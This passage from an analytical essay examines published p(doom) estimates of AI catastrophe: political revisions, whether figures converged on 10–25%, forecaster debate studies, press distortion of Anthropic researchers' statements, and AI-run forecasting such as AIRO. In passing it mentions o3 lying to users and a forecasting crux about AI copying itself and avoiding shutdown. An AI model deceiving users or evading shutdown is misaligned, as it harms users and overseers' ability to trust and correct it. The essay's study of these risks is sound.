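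In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, recorded in August 2026, Mowshowitz argued that which party controls the Senate matters more than any one candidate's plan for AI. He also said that good odds would require a "reasonably unprecedented" degree of international cooperation. By late November, the Democrats had won the Senate, though they wouldn't take control until January, and the American and Chinese leaders had talked about joint guardrails for AI. Mowshowitz sounded more hopeful in his Thanksgiving newsletter, where he thanked everyone who was "increasingly rallying to fight the good fight", but he gave no probability with his thanks. The talk of guardrails also lacked details and fell far short of the cooperation he had described in August.

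Other statements from 2026 are calls for action, which people make at very different levels of p(doom). Axios reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed banning superintelligence. In December, according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei listed five things that AI legislation should include. Neither proposal shows that the person making it had become more worried. Amodei could have kept his estimate at 25% and spoken up because he saw that Congress might now listen.

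Daniel Kokotajlo's group wrote its call for action as a story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the plan begins in much the same situation as the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, with the world heading for a badly controlled intelligence explosion. In the plan, however, America makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would. Like Tom's two branches, the two stories each follow a different policy, but the plan describes what the group hopes for and gives no estimate of how likely the good choices are.

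People who give different odds can also agree on policy. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree mainly about how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029, though neither thinks their probabilities are hugely different. Patel reports that both think the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a global treaty.

### Political comment in numerical form?

A sceptic could say that these revisions are ordinary political opinions expressed as percentages. Marcus's post is mostly an attack on Musk, and readers who dislike Musk may find the 3% estimate convincing for that reason alone.

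The political scientist Seva Gunitsky describes the figures that people exchanged in September 2026 as a "bidding war over the doomsday odds". In *We’re all going to die?* (2026), he argues that a p(doom) presents uncertainty as risk and so creates an illusion of precision. He uses "risk" when past cases show how often something happens and "uncertainty" when there are no cases to count. He does not object to the numbers if everyone understands them as degrees of confidence.

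His point applies more to the gap between 40% and 10% than to the chance of an election result. Tom can estimate that chance from polls and past elections, but he has nothing similar for the gap. The size of his revision depends just as much on the gap, so knowing exactly who will win doesn't make the nine points any more precise.

Marcus's 3% is hard to reconstruct from the reasons he gives. He puts the chance that Musk will have a billion robots near zero for this decade and not much higher for the next. If he gave it 5%, the robots would have to lead to extinction 60% of the time to account for the whole 3%. He mentions other routes, such as language models controlling drones or nuclear weapons, but doesn't say how much each contributes. The figure seems to reflect how shaken he was more than a calculation.

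Mowshowitz's complaint about energy has a different weakness, because an electricity shortage would slow American data centres, and in the same answer he counts slower progress as good news. He could reply that the shortage would only help China catch up, but he doesn't say which effect matters more to his p(doom). The same uncertainty applies to the ballot measures against data centres, which may be another reason nobody revised a figure over them.

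| Person | Change | Odds | Political reason | Other reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum participant | About 30% to about 25% (2023) | Divided by 1.3 | Governments began to take AI seriously | Less worry about misaligned AI in the next five years |
| Mowshowitz | 60% (2023) to 70% (April 2025) | Multiplied by 1.6 | People are failing to govern AI | Companies release misaligned models |
| Marcus | "Vanishingly unlikely" to "maybe 3%" (2025) | Unknown | Musk's power, with little regulation | xAI's poor control of Grok |
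| Mowshowitz | 70%, leaning higher (September 2025) | Multiplied by less than 1.6 | Chip exports and energy policy | Reinforcement learning harms alignment |

Researchers who estimate the probability of AI catastrophe are partly forecasting human choices. Similarly, an engineer who estimates the chance of a flood has to consider whether the city will repair its levees. Leaving out the city council would make the estimate worse, and including it doesn't make the estimate a political comment, even if the council looks bad as a result.

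Forecasts that don't involve governments also depend on people's choices. Labenz reported in August 2026 that the p(doom) of David Dalrymple, a researcher known as Davidad, had fallen from around 70% to under 5%. Dalrymple theorizes that training a model on written principles makes it good, that heavy reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers makes it bad, and that customers will push companies towards the safer method.

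The last step is a prediction about buyers and executives. Mowshowitz replied that people kept using o3 even though it lied to them, because it was the smartest model available. He added that a 95% chance of aligned AI only means that p(doom) is at least 5%, since people could still lose out if obedient superintelligences competed for resources. This exchange is about human behaviour as much as a forecast about Congress is, though it is not political comment.

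Tom could also publish the 40%, the 10% and the chance of an agreement separately. Only the chance of an agreement would have changed after the election, and readers who trust his view of AI but not his view of politics could substitute their own estimate of that chance.

Another check is whether a figure falls again when the politics improves. Marcus wrote in July 2025 that Musk's political capital was already shrinking, and Hashim counts Musk among the biggest losers of the midterms. If the 3% was a forecast rather than a protest, Musk's loss of influence should have lowered it somewhat, other things being equal.

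## Whether the figures converged on 10 to 25 percent after 2023

Published figures did not converge on 10% to 25% after 2023, though a newspaper reader could easily think they did, because Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio have all given figures in that range. Convergence would require that people outside the range moved towards it, that the spread between people shrank, and that both held when everyone answered the same question. The evidence on the first condition is mixed, and the other two were not met.

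### Counting the lists

In December 2026, Wikipedia's table had 39 rows. Eight were entirely within 10% to 25%: Amodei, Bengio, Hinton, Musk, Vitalik Buterin, Toby Ord, the podcaster Lex Fridman and Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission. Thirteen were at 50% or above, six were below 10%, and three were ranges that ended at 10%. The other nine were ranges too wide to place in any of these groups, such as Jan Leike's 10% to 90%.

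Hinton is in the 10% to 25% band only if we use his all-things-considered estimate of 10% to 20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* instead quotes his independent impression of more than 50%, and using that figure would change the totals to seven and fourteen.

Scott Alexander drew up the earliest dated list in March 2023, with figures for seven people including himself. A year later, Thomas's *Spectator* article *Are we ready for P(doom)?* reprinted PauseAI's figures for 17 people. The table below leaves out groups, such as "AI safety researchers", and counts a range only if all of it falls between 10 and 25 percent.

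| List | People | Wholly within 10–25% | At 50% or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, March 2023 | 7 | 1 (14%) | 2 (29%) |
| Thomas, March 2024 | 17 | 5 (29%) | 5 (29%) |
| Wikipedia's *P(doom)*, first half of 2025 | 21 | 6 (29%) | 6 (29%) |
| Wikipedia's *P(doom)*, August 2025 | 33 | 6 (18%) | 14 (42%) |
| Wikipedia's *P(doom)*, March 2026 | 31 | 6 (19%) | 12 (39%) |
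| Wikipedia's table, December 2026 | 39 | 8 (21%) | 13 (33%) |

The share of listed people whose estimates fell between 10 and 25 percent was lower in December 2026 than in March 2024. The lists come from three compilers who worked differently, so a difference of a few percentage points means little, but convergence should have produced a clear rise in that share.

The first row is especially weak evidence. Alexander was listing people who were already concerned, so he left out critics like Yann LeCun. He also warned that the list wrongly made it look as if everyone except Eliezer Yudkowsky was at 50% or below, because he had trouble thinking of other famous pessimists who had given a number.

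The median in the December table is between 10% and 25%, even though 22 of the 30 people whose figures can be placed are outside that band. Nine are below it, eight are in it and thirteen are above it, so the 15th and 16th values both fall inside. These counts leave out nine rows that are too wide to place. Someone who reported only the median could truthfully say that "the typical figure" is between 10% and 25%, but a reader might then imagine a consensus that doesn't exist.

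### Changed minds and changed membership

A list's average can change because the people on it revise their figures, or because people join and leave. (Compilers' corrections are a third cause, which has nothing to do with anyone's opinion.)

The average of a list of estimates can move into the 10 to 25 percent range because the people on the list changed, even if nobody revised their estimate. Suppose a list has four people, at 2%, 30%, 50% and 70%, for an average of 38%. If the compiler drops the person at 70% and adds three critics, at 1%, 5% and 8%, the average falls to 16%, although nobody on the new list has a figure between 10% and 25%.

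To separate the two causes, let M be the average of everyone on a list, and S the average of only those people who are on both the old list and the new one. Then:

change in M = (S new − S old) + [(M new − S new) − (M old − S old)]

The first part is the change among people who stayed, and the second is the effect of people joining and leaving. In the example, the three who stayed average 27.3% both times, so the first part is zero and the whole 22-point fall comes from people joining and leaving.

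Wikipedia's table has changed in much the same way. Between the first half of 2025 and August 2025, the number of people listed at 50% or above rose from six to fourteen, mostly because the table gained seven new people at that level, including Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy. The editors also changed Bengio's figure from 20% to 50% without any new statement from him.

The more recent rise, from six people in the band in March 2026 to eight in December, came entirely from the editors' changes to the rows for Bengio and Musk. It also did not reflect a change in anyone's views. None of the nine people added to the table in those months has a figure wholly within the band.

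### The same people over time

Following individuals is a better test. Of the 17 people in Thomas's article, 15 were still in Wikipedia's table in December 2026, and seven of those had the same entry. Five of the 15 were in the 10–25% band in 2024, and six were in December 2026. The sixth is Musk, whose entry changed from 20–30% to 10–20%. But he was already saying "up to 20%" in March 2024, so the compilers may have chosen different remarks.

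The spread among these 15 people has hardly changed. LeCun was below 0.01% on both lists. Yudkowsky was above 99% on PauseAI's list and is above 95% on Wikipedia's, but that difference may come from the compilers rather than a change in his estimate.

Among people not in the table, Alexander fell into the 10 to 25 percent band, and Liam Robins rose into it in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*. Gary Marcus rose toward it. But Zvi Mowshowitz moved further above the band, Nathan Young moved further below it, and David Dalrymple reportedly crossed from one side of it to the other. These cases are too few and too evenly split to show a trend.

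Some estimates were already between 10 and 25 percent before 2023. Ord's 10% dates from 2020, and Dan Hendrycks recalls that his own estimate was in that range in 2021. AI Impacts' table also lists a 2019 estimate from Rohin Shah, who gave a 10% chance that AI would not go well without additional safety work by people concerned about the long-term future.

### Eight people, several questions

The eight people in the 10 to 25 percent band agree less than they appear to. Ord's figure covers a hundred years, while Fridman's, Amodei's and Bengio's have no time limit, and the four figures don't all refer to the same outcome. Khan's entry has no definition.

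Hinton's and Musk's figures match most closely, as each has accepted about 10 percent for something like the end of humanity within roughly a decade. But both were already in the 10 to 25 percent range, so their agreement isn't evidence that anyone's estimate changed.

The same group's estimate can fall inside or outside the 10 to 25 percent range depending on which outcome they are forecasting. In the 2022 tournament that compared AI experts with superforecasters, the experts' median was 12% for a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 but far below 10% for extinction.

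### Why the band looks crowded

One likely reason is that the people in this range are famous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, argues that there is broad consensus that misaligned AI is a serious threat. As support, it quotes Bengio's 20% and Amodei's 10% to 25%. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming that AI can outperform humans at every task. The other 62% gave a lower chance. Nobody appears to have counted how often the press repeats each person's figure, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

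There is better evidence that people round their estimates. Every number from 5% to 95% in Wikipedia's December table is a multiple of five, except Buterin's 12%. If people round to the nearest ten, anyone who believes 6% or 7% will say 10%, which falls within the 10 to 25 percent range. Rounding also helps explain why Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Emad Mostaque are all at exactly 50%. It can make people's estimates look closer together than they are, but it can't explain convergence over time unless people have started rounding more.

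People may also lean towards figures they have already heard, which psychologists call anchoring. The organisers of the 2022 tournament found that the public's answers depended heavily on how the question was put. When they asked for a percentage, the median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. When they asked for odds instead and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to less than one in ten million. It isn't clear how much of the drop came from the examples and how much from the change of format.

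Experts may be less easily swayed, though the tournament's results can't show whether they are. Its reading material on AI included seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. If the experts were influenced by those forecasts, their estimates would have moved towards 5%, which is below the 10–25% band.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a test of whether argument brings people's figures together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, conducted it in April and May 2023 with 22 people. They were well informed, had plenty of time and answered the same question. Argument should bring figures together most easily under these conditions, if it does so at all.

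Eleven participants were sceptics who had said in the tournament that the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

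The main question, which everyone answered, was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than usual. It required human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A takeover that left billions of people alive and reasonably prosperous wouldn't count.

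The participants read background material, debated on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the main question. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

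| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20. The odds implied by the concerned group's median were 333 times those implied by the sceptical group's at the start, and still about 208 times at the end.

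Six concerned participants lowered their figures and none raised theirs. But three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI (GPT-4 had just come out). One had shifted some probability from catastrophe to takeover, which the definition mostly excluded, and one gave no reason. The sixth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and this was the only reason given that could easily have come from the debate. Some sceptics raised their figures and others lowered them, which is why their median rose while their mean fell.

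The concerned group's mean fell into the 10% to 25% band while the question and the group's members stayed the same. This is the best evidence for convergence in the record, but one person who went from 60% to 30%, partly because of the public's response to AI, accounts for 2.7 points of the 4.6-point drop. The average of all 22 people was already in the band at the start, at about 14.5%, even though no sceptic was above 3%.

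In a survey at the end, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. The sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die, while the concerned thought people would survive only if many things went right. The sceptics also gave little weight to long theoretical arguments without real examples.

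One of the best cruxes was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group would find AI capable of copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even the answer to this was expected to close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This is partly because a sceptic who puts the probability at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, since a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

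Changing the question narrowed the gap between the groups much more than debate did. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including AI killing half of humanity or making life miserable, the median sceptic gave a probability of 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. The groups disagreed mostly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

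The study also supports the idea that people follow their peers. For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind among trusted people would suggest surprising new information. Peer influence would tend to hold each camp together, so it could just as easily keep the two camps apart as draw everyone towards 10% to 25%.

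### Newer tests

Those discussions took place more than three years ago, before AI agents became widespread. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with two opposed groups. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would sway them more than theory. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was at least a partial demonstration, so asking the same 22 people again would now be a good test.

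*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a larger exercise, a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered in rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's. Their median ratings of expected harm clustered around "substantial", but they too still disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are. The paper suggests adversarial collaboration, the method used with the 22 forecasters, as a possible remedy. But *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses arguments about AI on Fridman's podcast, points out that months of such work with small groups had produced little convergence.

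The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. On that record, neither group had an obvious reason to defer to the other. The questions also covered subjects such as climate change and pandemics, so they are only a rough guide to which group is right about AI.

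The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In June 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported the first repeat of an earlier question, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Another wave of the survey, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. If the institute asks the same people that question again, researchers will be able to measure convergence without changes in the wording or the panel's membership affecting the result.

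## What the figures are meant to do and how far they report belief

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the AI industry, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no probability. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%.

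Coxon described what other people believe, with a deadline about four years away, while Hubinger gave a lower bound on his own belief for the period until September 2036. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that developers think extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Coxon gave an argument as well as a percentage, and *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets it out carefully. He thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure of the race, though he didn't call it fake. He thought researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. Reporters changed his percentage,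 even though it is easier to repeat than the argument.

### How the figure changed on the way

Several of the errors come from confusing "the decade", which ends around 2030, with "a decade", which lasts ten years. Axios opened its report with three researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", though only Coxon had given that deadline. Shendruk moved Hubinger's figure to 2030. Novara Media made the opposite mistake in its headline, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, which extends Coxon's deadline inside quotation marks.

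Other reports changed the speaker or the number. 凤凰网 attributed the "more than 10%" to Coxon and called him a top safety researcher, which he wasn't. It was retelling a *Business Insider* story, where the mistake may have started. Briefly's *Shut It Down* presents Hubinger as a former employee, but he still works at Anthropic, which is the most striking thing about his post. Axios's guide to how AI might kill everyone reduced the claim to "a non-zero chance". Someone compiling estimates who combined the wrong two articles could record Coxon's as more than 10% by 2030, a figure nobody gave.

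Professional forecasters also sometimes report a probability as a more specific claim than the speaker made. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes Dario Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Amodei told Axios it was the chance that things go "really, really badly", and he gave no deadline.

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). He thinks timing explains much of the difference, because Americans had turned against data centres since the spring. He also cites what economists call an information cascade, in which people see that many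 others have endorsed a belief and stop weighing their own evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's larger audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma.

### Why "more than 10%" can't show a fall

Hubinger seems to have given a much higher figure before. In an older online discussion about pausing AI, a commenter put p(doom) at "around 80%" and said they preferred government-enforced safety rules to a global pause. A reply addressed the commenter by what appears to be Hubinger's username.

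His later estimate of more than 10% is consistent with his earlier 80%, so his belief may not have changed at all. A careless compiler could report a fall from 80% to 10%, which would divide the odds he gave by 36.

Even an exact 10% could be consistent with the earlier 80%, because "doom" may include futures that people survive and the earlier figure had no stated deadline. For example, someone might give doom of any kind an 80% chance, think half of those futures would kill everyone, and expect a quarter of the deadly ones within ten years. That person would put extinction within a decade at 10% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25).

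A lower bound this far below the speaker's likely estimate is a poor report of belief, but it works well as a warning because 10% is already alarming and is easier to defend than 80%. It isn't known whether Hubinger chose it for that reason.

### What people use a figure for

Coxon and Hubinger both take extinction seriously, yet one resigned and the other stayed. Their beliefs about the overall risk can't explain that, because the decision to quit depends on what difference quitting would make. Two researchers could publish the same p(doom) of 12% and disagree about whether their own work affects it. If one thinks her work lowers the risk from 12.001% to 12%, she can expect it to save about 80,000 lives, which is a very good reason to stay. The other has no such reason if he thinks the risk is 12% either way.

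People who have already decided to stay also have a motive to believe their presence helps. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China inside Anthropic, which could help justify pressing ahead. He had less to protect by then. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owns a stake in OpenAI. Giving up the shares is good evidence he was sincere, but it doesn't show what probability he had in mind.

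Among colleagues, a p(doom) quickly conveys how large a problem seems. Axios suggests that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. Colleagues also know the context that the speaker leaves out. In November 2025 Hubinger published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document he had written for Anthropic staff, in which he called most current models "pretty well aligned". Anyone who had read it would have understood that his 10% was about future systems, while strangers on X needed a follow-up post to learn this.

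The public interprets the same number very differently. Axios compares it to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of catastrophe. The computer scientist Cal Newport seems to have taken it as a threat rather than a forecast, judging by his title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

Somebody who wants to warn the public needs a figure that is frightening but believable, which may differ from their actual estimate. Geoffrey Hinton has said that he gives his number mainly to convey that the risk is serious. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. If Coxon and Marks are right, public figures from inside the companies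 are too low, whereas critics who suspect marketing think they are too high. Both could be right about different people, so a reader can't correct the figures by raising or lowering them all by the same amount.

People can also give a p(doom) to show that they belong to a group. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* complains that people in Silicon Valley trade these numbers "a bit like baseball cards". Wanting to fit in can distort the figures people give. In a circle where most people say 20%, a newcomer who believes 1% may fear looking naive, and one who believes 95% may fear looking like a crank, so both have a reason to give a figure closer to 20% or say nothing.

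### Shading an answer without meaning to

In a discussion of a 2021 survey, one participant described giving lower probabilities than usual when talking to people whom high ones might put off. They did this unintentionally and realised only after two such conversations. These were probabilities of AI arriving within about ten years, not of catastrophe. In an earlier survey about AI risk, the same person gave their real figures, but felt uneasy answering 65% where they expected respected colleagues to say 10%.

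The person who ran the 2021 survey thought researchers were commonly under pressure to understate the risk. He argued that someone who calls a strange risk unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a doomsday prophet. If he was right, people would be expected to give higher figures when they answer anonymously.

His own results seemed to fit. He had asked 44 people who work on the long-term effects of AI about the risk from systems that don't do what people intended, and their median answer was 30%, higher than most figures that individuals had published. But three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower answers, and another survey at about the same time had a median of 10%, even though its question also covered misuse of AI.

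Some of that gap may be an audience effect in the other direction. Respondents knew that the author, who worked at Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was very worried. His sample also included more of his own colleagues, whose median was 70%. The other survey offered 14 possible answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have pulled answers down by making low ones seem normal. With so many differences between the surveys, nobody can say how much people shade their public figures, or even in which direction on average.

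### No reference class, theory or track record

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a published probability may be worthless as evidence even if it is what the researcher sincerely believes. They reach this conclusion by asking what could justify trusting someone else's probability.

AI extinction has no reference class, meaning a set of similar past events from which to estimate its probability. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid destroying civilisation without having seen it happen, because they can calculate orbits from physics, but nobody has equations that predict what a superintelligence would do. Forecasters are left with their own judgement, and none has a record of predicting extinctions that might give others reason to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by Shendruk, write that forecasters of AI extinction "aren’t drawing on any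 special knowledge, evidence, or models", and they therefore think governments shouldn't base policy on these numbers.

A comment on the newsletter AI Snake Oil argues that AI risk lacks a sensible baseline. Forecasters can state the risk from an asteroid if nobody does anything, because the asteroid comes anyway, but AI would not exist if nobody did anything. The comment suggests that forecasters get around this by imagining that AI becomes more capable while safety work makes no progress, which is unrealistic because companies need their products to be reliable.

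That objection is fair for a figure that assumes no safety effort, but it doesn't apply to an unconditional one, which already accounts for whatever people are likely to do. A defender of p(doom) pointed out in another discussion that people sensibly ask whether their side will win a war, or whether a new virus will overwhelm the hospitals, although both depend on human choices.

The claim about track records is also now too sweeping. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts of AI progress with what had happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Some hunches about the speed of progress, which matters a great deal to most people's p(doom), have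 therefore deserved more trust than others. But being right about speed doesn't prove that someone is right about danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds for forecasts of danger.

### Only the survivors can keep score

Harford remarks that Philip Tetlock's method of setting a deadline and waiting to see whether a forecast comes true is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is human extinction.

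Forecasts of human extinction by September 2036 can be scored only if people are still alive then. In that case, a forecast of 0% will get a perfect Brier score, and the lowest forecast will always score best, even if the true risk was 50%.

A good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a forecaster's estimates of small risks are accurate. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for a wrong probability is the square of the error. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% adds an average penalty of 0.01, while saying 2% when the true chance is 1% adds only 0.0001, even though the estimate is twice the true risk. A forecaster could therefore give double the true probability for every small risk for years and still rank among the best.

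Harford also doubts that an accurate figure would be much use. He retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been exactly right, but the planners hadn't seriously considered what form the computing would take, which turned out to be laptops and games consoles rather than mainframes. Similarly, someone who knew for certain that the risk from AI was 10% still wouldn't know whether to worry about stolen models, engineered viruses or a badly trained superintelligence.

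### Forecasts that change what people do

Some predictions aren't attempts to describe the future. Harford takes an example from Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy*, about an astrologer whom Louis XI of France planned to execute. When the king asked the astrologer to predict his own death, the astrologer saved himself by answering that he would die three days before the king.

Publishing a p(doom) can also affect the outcome it predicts. The figure could be self-fulfilling if it discourages people from acting, which is why Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book site calls a single figure "defeatist". It could also be self-defeating. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 30% if the public stays calm and 10% if the public demands strict rules. If she publishes 30%, the public takes fright and demands the rules, and the risk falls to 10%. If she publishes 10%, the public stays calm and the risk stays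 at 30%, so her figure is wrong in both cases. Publishing both estimates with their conditions would avoid this problem because they remain right whatever the public does, which strongly supports the site's request for several probabilities.

### Probabilities without frequencies

The best-known reply to critics of such numbers is Scott Alexander's 2024 blog post defending probabilities for events that have no frequency. He argued that a percentage is just a clearer way of saying "unlikely" or "quite possible", and isn't meant to show how much the speaker knows. A person can give 50% both to a coin landing heads, after testing it a thousand times, and to a question they know nothing about.

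New evidence affects those two 50%s differently. If a coin is certainly fair, one head leaves the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%. If the coin is equally likely to be weighted 75% towards heads or 75% towards tails, one head raises that chance to 62.5%. So Hubinger could answer critics who find his figure falsely precise by adding how far he expects the next year's evidence to move it.

Alexander's defence shows that a p(doom) is a legitimate way to state an opinion, but Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of it and still ask why a government should act on that opinion.

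### Forecasting disasters that leave witnesses

Tetlock and his colleagues are trying to answer that question by forecasting smaller disasters as well. Three days after Coxon resigned, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project that Harford describes. Four leading AI models each search the web, give a probability for each question and explain it briefly. The institute publishes the median and updates it weekly.

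The table compares AIRO's first forecasts with those of the institute's panel of human experts, who had answered a similar question in May and June. A global catastrophe here means that at least 10% of the world's population dies.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO: global catastrophe caused by AI | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Human experts: the same | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
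| AIRO: global catastrophe from any cause | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

Harford reports a figure of less than 5% by 2050 for AI, which doesn't match the launch post, perhaps because the dashboard had changed by the time he looked.

AIRO's estimate of the risk is much lower than Hubinger's. If the risk it estimates is constant between 2030 and 2050, AIRO implies about a 2% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by September 2036. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone by then at more than 10%.

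Nobody can settle that disagreement before 2036, but AIRO also covers events that people can check sooner. These include AI incidents above a set level of harm, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Researchers still need to know which of these events would be evidence about extinction. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions meant to inform the debate about AI risk.

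Estimating the risk of large disasters from small ones still takes judgement. A deadly accident might show that AI systems are harder to control than sceptics thought, and so raise the risk of extinction. It might also frighten governments into strict rules that lower it. If the danger comes only from systems far more capable than today's, a few years without disasters before they are built would be weak evidence of safety.

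AIRO also has the advantage of asking the same questions every week. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger compares such tracking to the surveys that have recorded professional forecasters' expectations of inflation since the 1960s. A consistent series could reveal a small change of opinion that would not show up in a figure like Hubinger's "more than 10%". But AIRO replaces its models as better ones appear, and the first four models' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Adding a new model could therefore make the median jump, just as the average of a public list can move when nobody on it has changed their mind.

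It isn't clear how far to trust AI forecasters on this subject. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but human and AI superforecasters alike have kept underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

Faster AI progress alone wouldn't bring AIRO's estimate close to Hubinger's. When the institute told each model to assume AI capabilities at the high end of its own forecast for March 2027, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.7%. That result depends on how well the models answer conditional questions, and in the institute's test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Its researchers are now testing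 conditional predictions with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcome with the models' predictions.
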